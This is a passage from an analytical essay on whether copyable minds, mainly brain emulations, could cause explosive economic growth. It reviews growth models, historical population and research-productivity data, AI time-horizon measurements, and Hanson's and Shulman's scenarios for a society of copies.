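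In a variant of the 1998 model, technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed rate. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.24 is then enough to make growth accelerate without limit. Hanson set this result aside to keep his estimates conservative, but later economists have made it central to the debate.

### Where ideas come from

Most of the recent models use an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, known as an idea production function:

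growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ, at most 1, again allows for duplicated work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, doubling the level of technology makes the next 1% of progress eight times as hard.

With a fixed number of researchers, progress keeps slowing. Suppose technology initially improves by 1% a year and β is 3. Technology then takes 233 years to double and almost 1,900 more to double again. If the number of researchers instead grows by 4% a year and λ is 1, technology's growth rate settles at 4%/3, or about 1.3% a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this to AI. It argues that falling AI costs act like growth in the number of AI researchers, and that AI researchers' progress can't stay exponential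 without them.

Emulations would increase L even if nobody spent more on research. If the supercomputer trend continued, a constant hardware budget would buy about 1.4 times as many emulated researchers each year as the year before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. With those values, technology would eventually improve by about 11% a year, compared with 1.25% when the number of researchers grows by 4% a year. Technology would reach the faster rate only once emulated researchers greatly outnumbered living ones, and only if hardware kept getting cheaper at the same pace.

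### The condition for an explosion

If the economy also reinvests what it produces, growth can speed up indefinitely. Let output be

Y = A^σ × K^(1−γ)

where K is everything people can build, including emulations. The exponent σ says how strongly technology raises output. The share γ belongs to fixed factors, such as land, which no amount of investment can multiply. Suppose that people reinvest a constant fraction of output, that capital doesn't wear out, and that a constant fraction of K consists of emulated researchers. Capital then grows at a rate proportional to A^σ × K^(−γ), and technology at a rate proportional to K^λ × A^(−β).

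Now let capital double. The economy is more crowded, which by itself divides capital's growth rate by 2^γ. But there are also twice as many researchers, so technology can rise by a factor of 2^(λ/β) before research slows to its old pace. That rise multiplies output by 2^(λσ/β). Growth speeds up if the gain from better technology outweighs the loss from crowding, which happens when

λσ/β > γ.

Once technology and capital are growing in step, each doubling then takes a constant proportion less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to a finite total, as they did for Solomonoff's designers, so the equations reach infinity on a particular date.

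With λ and σ at 1 and β at 3, the left side is one third. Land and natural resources might account for a tenth of output, so the condition holds comfortably. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the ratio at 0.32 and conclude that growth would explode even if buildable inputs had a combined power as low as 0.68. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, reach far more cautious conclusions but use values that give 0.33. Both papers took their figures from the same study of American research, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The condition would hold even with Hanson's cautious powers, which leave 0.23 for fixed factors.

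Growth accelerates more slowly than the word "explosion" suggests. For these values, each doubling of capital multiplies its growth rate by 2^((λσ − βγ)/(σ + β)), which is 2^0.175, or 1.13, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. If the first took 18 months, capital would grow a thousandfold in about nine years and a millionfold in twelve, and would become infinite after thirteen. If γ were 0.23 instead of 0.1, capital would take 29 years to become infinite.

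### What infinity means here

Nobody expects an infinite economy. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of population figures. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that the curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Birth rates had fallen long before that date, and it has now passed with a little over eight billion people alive.

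If a model's equations predict infinite growth by a certain date, something they leave out must limit growth before then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that such a model can still be useful if it describes growth well over many orders of magnitude before it fails. One likely limit is the minimum time each round of the feedback loop takes, since an economy has to build chip factories and power stations before it can use them. Once growth reaches that limit, it is still fast but only exponential.

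Suppose capital in the example above could never double in less than six months. Growth would accelerate for about nine years, during which capital would increase roughly 500-fold, and then capital would double every six months. That couldn't last either, because the sunlight reaching Earth carries about 9,000 times as much power as people use today, which allows only 13 doublings of energy use. Better efficiency would let output grow further, but not forever.

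Whether emulations could transform the world depends little on whether the curve is truly hyperbolic. A 500-fold increase in nine years would meet Hanson's definition of a Singularity, and probably Vinge's test that old models become useless.

### When the scarce input governs

The explosion model assumes that enough capital can make up for any shortage of land. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and in the model above it is 1. If it is below 1, inputs are complements, and output depends mostly on whichever is scarcest. For example, a restaurant with one stove can't serve many more dinners with a thousand cooks than with three.

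Take an elasticity of one half, and suppose that labour and everything else start with equal shares of income. If E is the amount of labour and X the amount of everything else, both starting at 1, output is

Y = 1 / (0.5/E + 0.5/X).

Doubling labour raises output by a third, and ten times as much labour raises it by 82%. Infinite labour only doubles output, because the 0.5/X term remains. In Jones and Tonetti's general formula, if inputs with a share s of income become infinitely plentiful and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1 − ε)), where ε is the elasticity.

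| Elasticity | One third of income | One half | Two thirds (all wages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 8 | 27 |

The first column is Jones and Tonetti's example, in which AI does half of all paid work, roughly the share that someone could do remotely with a computer. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited desk work of every kind would make the economy only about 19% larger (their paper gives 18%). Infinite software would add about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5.

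Erdil and Besiroglu get much larger increases in output from similar assumptions. If machines can do an unlimited amount of 90% of tasks and the elasticity is one half, they calculate that output rises a hundredfold, while Jones and Tonetti's formula gives tenfold. The results differ because Erdil and Besiroglu move all the displaced workers and machines into the remaining tenth of tasks, giving each task ten times as much input, while Jones and Tonetti keep the inputs to those tasks unchanged.

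Which is right depends on what is scarce. An accountant who loses her job to an emulation could retrain as a nurse or an electrician, which would ease a shortage of people for hands-on work but not a shortage of land.

A one-time gain could also feel explosive if it came quickly. Doubling output in ten years would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth. Erdil and Besiroglu call this a level effect because growth returns to normal afterwards.

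### Thinkism

In a 2008 essay, the writer Kevin Kelly gave the name "thinkism" to the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He objected that knowledge also comes from experiments, many of which take a fixed amount of time. Faster-thinking researchers, for example, couldn't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also says that even an optimal reasoner would need to experiment.

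Emulated researchers would quickly be held up by the time it takes to build physical equipment. A physicist running at a hundred times real time would experience the wait for the next particle accelerator as centuries. Checking ideas also takes resources. In the model in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), the resources needed for screening and testing can rise until the stock of useful knowledge stops growing, even though researchers keep having ideas.

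Energy is a more immediate constraint. On today's chips, a million emulations would use about four times the world's electricity. Supplying it would require new power stations, and designing them faster wouldn't shorten physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) treats some physical tasks as permanent bottlenecks, so output can grow without limit only if the supply of those tasks, or the value of each extra unit of them, does too.

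But people can build more laboratories and power stations. The explosion model therefore counts them in K, along with the emulations, and γ covers only inputs that nobody can multiply. A thousand teams could run a thousand drug trials at once, and better researchers could choose more informative trials or learn more from old data. Kelly's objection therefore applies mainly to the speed of growth. It makes doubling times of weeks very hard to believe, because each round of investment includes experiments and construction that take months or years. It is much weaker against the possibility of an economy that grows several times faster than ours for decades.

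The objection would be stronger if emulations came without good robots. Emulated engineers could then design power stations much faster than living crews could build them, and construction wages would soar while office wages collapsed.

### Why the forecasts differ

In the models Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones present in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, growth can explode if machines take over every task in making goods and finding ideas. If some essential tasks are hard to improve, they absorb a growing share of the economy's spending and limit how fast the whole economy grows.

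In a paper first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of an explosion in economic growth. He reasoned that if computers were becoming good substitutes for everything else, capital's share of income should be rising and productivity growth should be speeding up. He concluded that a singularity was not near. The first sign has since become a little stronger. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital's share of American business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023.

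Such tests would give little warning of emulations. An emulation would replace no workers until it worked, and hardly any if it cost $40,000 an hour to run. The statistics could look normal until the price fell below a professional's wage.

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year. After reviewing the arguments on both sides, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against confidence in this estimate because it applies growth models far outside the conditions in which the models have been tested.

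Jones and Tonetti simulate automation and research speeding each other up. They run the simulation first with machines improving at the rate they have across American business, and then with machines everywhere improving as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in all business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person | 2.5% a year in 2075 | 9.6% a year in 2040 |
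| Income per person, compared with the old trend | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Infinite income | Not in the main case | Just before 2060 |

By 2050, income per person in the computer-industry case is 7.4 times the old trend.

Growth explodes in these simulations only when machines take over the last tasks that need people. If 3% of tasks stay human forever, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. If machines improve at the rate of the business sector as a whole, the two futures would be indistinguishable for the next 75 years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) also concludes that growth will not speed up until machines do the vast majority of the hard-to-automate tasks.

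Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and some have since changed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that the fastest case now has growth of 13% in 2040. The blogger still finds that too slow and expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes an intermediate model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

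### From AI to emulations

Most of these models are about AI, and emulations would differ from it in ways that affect the results. One difference is that emulations could do a wider range of tasks. Jones and Tonetti list work that people will probably still do for several decades, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class or negotiating a delicate business deal. An emulated negotiator could handle the deal by video on her first day, and an emulated electrician would need only a good robot body. AI may have to take over mental work one task at a time, but a working emulation would have all of a person's mental skills from the start, so the remaining bottlenecks would be physical.

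Emulations do much worse on cost. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate when copyable workers could produce growth above 30% a year without technical progress. If the economy saves a fifth of its output, a machine that does one person's work must cost no more than about $15,000. They thought hardware might already be that cheap, because they assumed matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. An emulation needs about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and a great deal of memory. The 20,000 H100s needed to run one would cost $600 million at their price of $30,000 a chip, which is 40,000 times the $15,000 limit.

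At a tenfold improvement every 6.5 years, closing that gap would take 30 years, until about 2056. On the same trend, emulations could compete with a $200-an-hour professional by about 2041. For the fifteen years in between, it might pay to copy the mind of a surgeon or a lawyer but not that of a typical worker, and growth might rise without exploding.

Forecasts that depend on better software apply poorly to emulations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI researchers could produce more than 300 years of ordinary technical progress in a decade. That estimate requires the effective number of researchers to grow about fivefold every year, and much of that growth would come from programs that do the same work with less computing. Programmers can redesign an AI model from scratch, but they could make an emulation more efficient only up to a point, because it has to keep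 following somebody's neurons and synapses. If hardware improved at its recent pace, spending on emulated researchers would have to rise about 3.5-fold every year to match fivefold growth.

Emulations might also spend money on themselves. The explosion model assumes that people reinvest a constant share of output, but an emulated lawyer who wants evenings off and a pleasant virtual house would leave less to reinvest than a machine with no desires. Hanson answers that investors would choose people willing to live on very little.

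The value of λ is less certain for emulations than for other researchers. Economists estimate research productivity from scientists with different teachers, temperaments and interests. A million copies of a dozen physicists would probably have the same ideas more often and so duplicate more of each other's work, which would lower λ. With β at 3 and fixed factors at a tenth of output, growth no longer explodes once λ falls to 0.3.

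## The record: what more minds have achieved so far

Nobody can measure λ for a million copied physicists, but there are records of what happened when the number of ordinary minds grew. The world's population is about two thousand times what it was when farming began, and American research effort has grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s. In the last few years, companies have also started running as many copies of AI systems as they can afford.

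### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Inventing a plough takes as much work for a village as for a continent, so doubling the population doubles the number of inventions that everyone can use. If p is population, A is the level of technology and g is a constant,

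growth rate of A = g × p.

His second assumption comes from Malthus. When technology improves, the population grows until people are as poor as before. Land is fixed, so if output is A × p^α, income per person is A × p^(α−1). For income to stay constant, population has to grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, which gives

growth rate of p = g × p/(1−α).

In other words, a population ten times as large should grow ten times as fast. Kremer's figures fit this roughly until the 1960s.

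| Year | Population | Growth per year over the following period |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

The population in 1960 was about 750 times that of 10,000 BC and was growing about 450 times as fast. Growth then slowed because richer families have fewer children, which Kremer's fuller model allows for. No one thinks brains became 450 times better over that period, so if Kremer is right, the earlier acceleration is the best historical evidence that more people can substitute for smarter people.

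But better farming also feeds more people, so a link between population and technology doesn't show which caused which. Kremer addressed this with a natural experiment: around 10,000 BC, rising seas split the world's people into groups that had almost no contact until about 1500.

| Region | Land, million km² | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
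| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |

Larger regions presumably started with more people, and by 1500 the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that chance alone would produce this order one time in 24 for the four larger regions, or one time in 120 with Flinders Island included.

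Those odds are weaker evidence than they seem, because the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, and five cases are too few to separate the causes. The formula predicts the densities less well than their ranking. Kremer set its constant to match the Old World's density in 1500, but it then predicts less than a sixth of the density he reports for the Americas. The formula is also extremely sensitive to that constant. If the constant were just 1% larger, the Old World's predicted population would become infinite before 1492.

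Emulations would avoid the Tasmanians' problem, since a saved copy of a toolmaker wouldn't forget how to make tools. Kremer also suggests that people may produce more research when they are richer, which would explain why some poor, populous countries have produced little. A copied scientist would keep her training even if she earned little.

But Kremer's inventors were different people, so each had a separate chance of success, while copies of one inventor would tend to miss the same things.

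### What the ancient figures are worth

Kremer took most of his population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, concludes that the atlas's figures before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries. For example, the atlas gives totals for Burma back to 400 BC, but the earliest count it cites is a count of houses from 1783.

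A more awkward problem for Kremer is that McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for AD 1 partly on the grounds that it fitted an exponential curve better than the alternatives did. That estimate therefore can't be used to test the curve's shape. Kremer got similar results from three other sets of estimates, but this is weak reassurance, because McEvedy and Jones had deliberately kept their world totals close to earlier ones.

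In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks the evidence fits a one-off jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as it fits a long acceleration.

Replying under the same post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the ancient data were bad and noted how much depends on the population in AD 1. With Kremer's figure of 170 million, growth averages 0.037% a year over the 10,000 years before AD 1 and 0.061% over the 1,500 years after. If the true figure was 50% higher, the averages become 0.042% and 0.034%, so growth slows instead of speeding up. Christiano still preferred a continuous acceleration because it fits the data after 1500, which are good.

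Even terrible data can rule out some growth rates. If the population had grown by 0.1% a year for the 10,000 years before AD 1, the world would have started with fewer than 8,000 people. Ancient growth must therefore have been far slower than the 2% a year of the 1960s. Nobody knows whether growth rose steadily with the number of people, as Kremer's theory requires, or in a few jumps that had other causes.

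### A smooth curve or a few jumps

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a smooth curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In simplified form his equation is

growth rate of y = s × y^B,

where y is output and s is a constant. He also added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention can shift everything that follows. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if B is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman's estimate is 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%.

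The equation projects that output will become infinite, with a median year of 2047 and a chance of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that this never happens. That absurdly small probability accounts for random shocks but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but he reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could collapse as well as grow explosively. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he granted that the data are so bad that fancy mathematics may offer no more insight than verbal debate.

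Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, instead fitted jumps in the growth rate to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. The estimates for early periods are population estimates converted into output, so they rest on many of the same guesses as Kremer's. Hanson replaced the estimates for the earliest dates with newer ones based on genetics. He then tried two ways of combining periods of steady growth.

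| Growth mode | Doubling time, four modes added together | Doubling time, three modes that interact |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Both versions fit the data about equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, but they differ on the present. In the three-mode version, which Hanson preferred, the economy is still partway through a slow change from farming to industry and will eventually double every 6.3 years. If the next jump is as large as earlier ones, the economy would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the four-mode version, the doubling time after the next jump could be anywhere from about three weeks to four years.

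The three-mode version, which produced the fastest forecasts, can now be checked against actual growth, and it did poorly. In this version, industry overtakes farming in 2020, when the equations make the economy's growth rate the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.5% a year. At that rate, world output would have doubled in about 13 years from 2000, but according to Roodman it took 19. In his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson concedes that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor".

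The jumps are also an imperfect guide to emulations because a sudden increase in the number of minds didn't cause them. They came from new ways to get food, and later from new ways to make things and share knowledge. Hanson suggests that a larger economy may offer more chances to find a new mode of growth, in which case more minds would help indirectly. The dispute is over whether copying workers would itself be such a mode.

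### Twenty-three times the research

Modern research is a closer comparison, because its figures are better and its workers are doing a job that emulations might do. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth = number of researchers × research productivity.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers in the American economy by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated men. By this measure, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Over the same period, the growth rate of how much the economy produces from given inputs fell by a little under half. Research productivity, which is that growth rate divided by research effort, therefore fell 41-fold.

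Computer chips show the same pattern. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity fell in crop yields, in the treatment of cancer and heart disease, and in more than 85% of the firms they studied.

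These figures support both sides of the argument about emulations. Research effort rose 23-fold without speeding up growth, but growth would have faded without the extra researchers, and progress continued as long as their numbers kept rising. The number of living researchers can't rise forever. Research effort grew by 4.3% a year, while even the high United Nations projection cited by Roodman has the world's population growing by only 0.7% a year in 2100. Emulated researchers could keep multiplying for as long as computers kept getting cheaper.

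The 41-fold fall in research productivity is also less bad than it sounds, because most of it reflects the rise in effort. Productivity here is growth divided by the number of researchers, and growth stayed fairly steady while that number rose 23-fold. A more useful measure is how many extra researchers each step of progress requires. In chips, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while transistor density grew by about 35%, so the number of researchers had to double only once for every five doublings of density. For the whole economy, with β at about 3, the number of researchers has to double three times for every doubling of technology.

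With that β, a sudden millionfold increase in researchers would raise technology a hundredfold before progress slowed to its old rate. If λ were only ½, because the newcomers duplicated each other's work, the gain would be tenfold. Either gain would be enormous, but progress would not stay unusually fast unless the number of researchers kept growing.

In one respect, emulations might do better than these figures imply. When research expands 23-fold, employers probably have to hire some people less suited to it. With emulations, they could copy the most gifted scientist as often as they liked.

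Researchers also dispute what the figures mean. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that American firms have been getting more patents from each unit of research, but that the firms' growth, after allowing for their patents, has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may just have become harder to sell.

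The two findings conflict less than their titles do. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, whereas a patent can cover a much smaller advance. They admit that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

The difference matters for emulations. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the remedy is more researchers, which AI systems could supply in large numbers. If Fort and colleagues are right, the obstacle comes later, between invention and economic growth. A million emulated chemists would then increase patents much faster than factory production. Emulated managers and sales staff might help, though they couldn't make customers replace equipment that still works.

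### Are corporations already superhuman?

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam argues that corporations are already minds far more capable than any person, and that they are already working to improve themselves. His favorite example is Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. This has continued for decades, with each doubling taking roughly the same time. Naam finds that impressive, but it isn't runaway improvement.

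This is a good argument against the idea that every feedback loop must explode. A corporation is also the right comparison for a crowd of emulations, since both are made of people who are individually no cleverer than before.

However, Intel can't copy its best engineers. To get another, it has to find someone, outbid other firms and wait while the new engineer learns the job, and that person may not be as good. Better processors give the engineers better tools but don't produce more engineers. Keeping the doubling time for chips constant took 18 times as many researchers, and the industry had to recruit all of them from a labour market that grows slowly.

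If emulations instead did all the research on chips, and each doubling of density halved the cost of running one, a fixed budget would pay for twice as many researchers after every doubling. Keeping the old pace would take only 1.14 times as many, so each doubling would take 0.57 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took two years, the doubling times would add up to 4.7 years. If the copies duplicated so much work that doubling their number multiplied their output by only 1.4, the total would be about ten years.

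Chips will not become infinitely dense by 2037, because each generation needs a new factory and transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms. But the calculation shows that Intel's steady pace is poor evidence about how fast copyable workers would make progress, because better chips don't add to Intel's human workforce as they would to a workforce of emulations.

### Minds that companies can already copy

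AI systems are the first minds that people can copy at will, if "mind" is the right word for them, so they should be the best available evidence of what copied minds could achieve. By 2025 they could do things that few people can. In July of that year, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school-age mathematicians.

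METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures each system's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time. Task length is defined by how long a skilled person takes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR put the longest horizon at about an hour and estimated that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report*, most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, and it has had to build harder ones as the systems improve.

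There are also early signs that AI is affecting jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found a 13% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, while more experienced people in the same jobs showed no such decline. AI systems may be doing work that beginners used to do, which would make the systems a kind of extra worker. But the decline in employment doesn't show how much more work is getting done in total.

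None of this isolates the effect of copying, because the models were improving the whole time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* finds that several measures of ability began to rise faster around 2024, when companies released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. A company that runs a million copies of this year's model has both more and better workers than it had last year. Prices and software tools have changed too. The Olympiad scores in particular seem to reflect a gain in ability, since a million copies of a 2023 model would probably not have earned a gold medal.

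The measures also mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that work whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Extra copies are also most useful when results are easy to check, so test scores may overstate what better models, or more copies of them, would do for an ordinary profession.

A cleaner test would give unsolved problems to one copy of an unchanging model, then to a thousand copies, then to a million. The results still might not apply to emulations, because today's AI systems are superb at some tasks and oddly bad at others, while an emulated lawyer would have a lawyer's ordinary mix of strengths.

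### AI will probably come first

It now looks as if AI will arrive before emulation, the reverse of the order in Hanson's 1994 scenario. AI systems already finish software tasks that take a skilled person many hours, while even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s.

AI is also likely to undercut emulations on price. The 20,000 chips that might run one emulation could run well over a thousand copies of a large AI model. The gap should persist as chips improve, because cheaper hardware helps both but only the AI can be freely redesigned. The brain evolved as living tissue, and much of it handles things like balance and digestion, which are no use for drafting a contract. An emulation has to reproduce most of that anyway.

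Very capable AI could bring emulation forward by tracing neurons and doing much of the modelling, but it would still have to wait for the laboratory work. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before anyone can measure how they learn, and a careful team would want to emulate a mouse before destroying a person's brain. Even if nearly everything worked the first time, the project would probably take six months to a year or more. An AI that could run it could presumably also do the emulated lawyer's job.

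Engineers might narrow the price gap by training a smaller neural network to imitate an emulation. The network might match a person's behaviour well for a few seconds, but nobody knows whether it would still learn and change its mind as the original would over several years. If it didn't, it would be a simulation in the sense used at the start rather than an emulation.

Some customers might hire an emulation at almost any price because they want a particular person, such as a family's grandmother or a company's founder. People might also trust an emulated human more than an AI. But an emulation with slightly wrong update rules could behave like someone on a strong drug, and its employers might take months to notice. The market for particular or trusted humans also looks small compared with the millions of jobs that the economic argument depends on.

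Emulations would have a much better chance if AI stopped improving, either because researchers got stuck or because governments halted development. On Schons's optimistic schedule, a halt would have to last roughly twenty years. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only about a one-in-three chance of lasting that long. It would also have to cover existing models, since companies could otherwise keep using them and leave emulations only the work that those models can't do.

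Governments would probably find it easier to restrict large collections of chips than to inspect what everyone's software is for. A halt enforced that way would also stop emulations, because each one needs its own data centre.

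## Predictions about a society of copied minds

A society could change a great deal while its economy grew at an ordinary pace. Even one emulated lawyer would force a court to decide whether she can own property, whether a copy inherits her debts, and whether deleting the copy is murder. If every copy had a vote, anyone with enough computers could win an election. Hanson guessed on Overcoming Bias that emulations would bring one of the four largest changes of the last hundred million years, and he later wrote a book about life after it.

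### Hanson's scenario

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, assumes that emulations are cheap and uses standard physics, economics and social science to work out the consequences. Where theory doesn't settle an assumption, he picks the most likely option or the one simplest to analyse. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He also assumes that people can make only limited tweaks to emulated minds, and that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive.

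As in Hanson's earlier models, competition between copies pushes wages down. He expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once engineers have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful tweaks. Most wages would go to copies of the thousand most productive originals, people as exceptional as Olympic gold medallists or heads of state. These copies would work perhaps 12 hours a day.

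A thousand scans would cost trillions of dollars even if each cost only a few billion. If only a dozen people were scanned, whoever controlled the copying might restrict supply and keep fees well above the cost of hardware. Wages might therefore stay high for some time after the first emulation, though they could go to the scans' owners.

Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls "spurs", would do most of the work. An emulation would copy itself in the morning, and the copy would do one task and then end or retire. Hanson estimates that this makes work two or three times cheaper. That is plausible because an emulation that works 12 hours a day needs hardware for all 24, while a spur needs it only while working. But whatever a spur learns about a client is lost when it ends or retires. Spurs could also keep secrets. If two negotiators sealed copies of themselves in a computer that can output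 only a yes or a no, one could show the other that her private information justified a deal without revealing the information.

Hanson expects emulations typically to run at 1,000 times human speed, with managers running faster and retired emulations much slower. At the typical speed, two emulations more than 15 kilometres apart would notice a delay in a virtual meeting. This is one reason he predicts that nearly all emulations would live in a few hot, crowded cities, with cooling pipes taking up about half the space.

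The cities depend heavily on that speed. At a hundred times real time, which may be possible one day, the 15 kilometres becomes 150. At five times it becomes 3,000, so an emulation in London could chat comfortably with one in Istanbul, and owners could put their computers wherever electricity was cheap.

### How far economics can reach

Slate Star Codex acknowledges that Hanson's stated odds are modest but finds so much detail implicitly overconfident, citing two pages on how people in the far future might swear. If a forecast has twenty independent details, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is about 12%.

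Hanson doesn't need all of his predictions to be right, and some assume much more than others. The prediction that wages will fall depends on free copying, competition and paying customers. The prediction about swearing depends on all of these, and also on emulated teams working under constant stress and reacting to it as stressed people do now.

The economist Bryan Caplan attacked Hanson's method on Econlib (2016). He asked why employers who could copy anyone wouldn't choose humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If they did, he argued, most of Hanson's social details would be roughly the opposite of what would happen. In *My Questions For Bryan* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked how many social science professors would have done the job better. Caplan answered that everything depends on who gets emulated, and that no standard theory covers this.

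Caplan's objection is strong against Hanson's predictions about culture and politics, but it barely weakens the prediction about wages, since docile copies would accept low pay even more readily.

A reader of Caplan's post asked what the emulations would produce, and for whom. Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy and cooling. That explains what they would buy, but not why there would be so many. Unlike people, software has no urge to have children, so the number of emulations would grow only while somebody profited from adding more or while emulations wanted copies.

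Hanson's least plausible assumption today is that emulations will arrive before human-level AI. AI will probably come first and do the same work for less money, so his book is most useful for thinking about a world in which AI progress has stalled.

### Groups of copies that accept deletion

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group. A superorganism could restart its workers from a rested state. It could train a thousand copies as chemists, each in a different way, then keep the best and delete the rest. It could also test one copy's loyalty exhaustively, trust every other copy made from the same file, and replace each one before experience changed its loyalty.

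When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modestly more productive group of emulations can outbid the others for computers. Emulations that insist on living longer can then no longer afford to run.

Shulman also suggests that a superorganism might accept losses in war that would be catastrophic for ordinary people. It might launch a surprise attack that would destroy an enemy completely, even if retaliation would kill 90% of its own population, because it could restore the dead from files as it built new hardware.

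The same loyalty could help keep the peace. Two countries that distrust each other could send joint teams of copies to inspect each other's laboratories, then reset the inspectors to an earlier state so they couldn't take secrets home. Shulman thinks such methods might eventually unite the world under a single authority, which could either protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent.

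Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that sharing values is an inefficient way to get cooperation. Teams and firms cooperate better than nations do, and even people who want the same thing often coordinate badly. Copies also have to adapt to different jobs, and what they learn may be impossible to merge into one mind. He argued that property and contracts would provide most of the same gains. For example, an emulation could agree before copying itself that each copy will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

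Shulman's argument is strongest for jobs where staying the same is an advantage, such as guarding a weapons store or inspecting a laboratory. It is weaker for law or chemistry. He allows for new saved states after training, but a chemist who keeps returning to an old state doesn't build up experience, and one who doesn't return may drift away from the group.

### Would the copies accept it?

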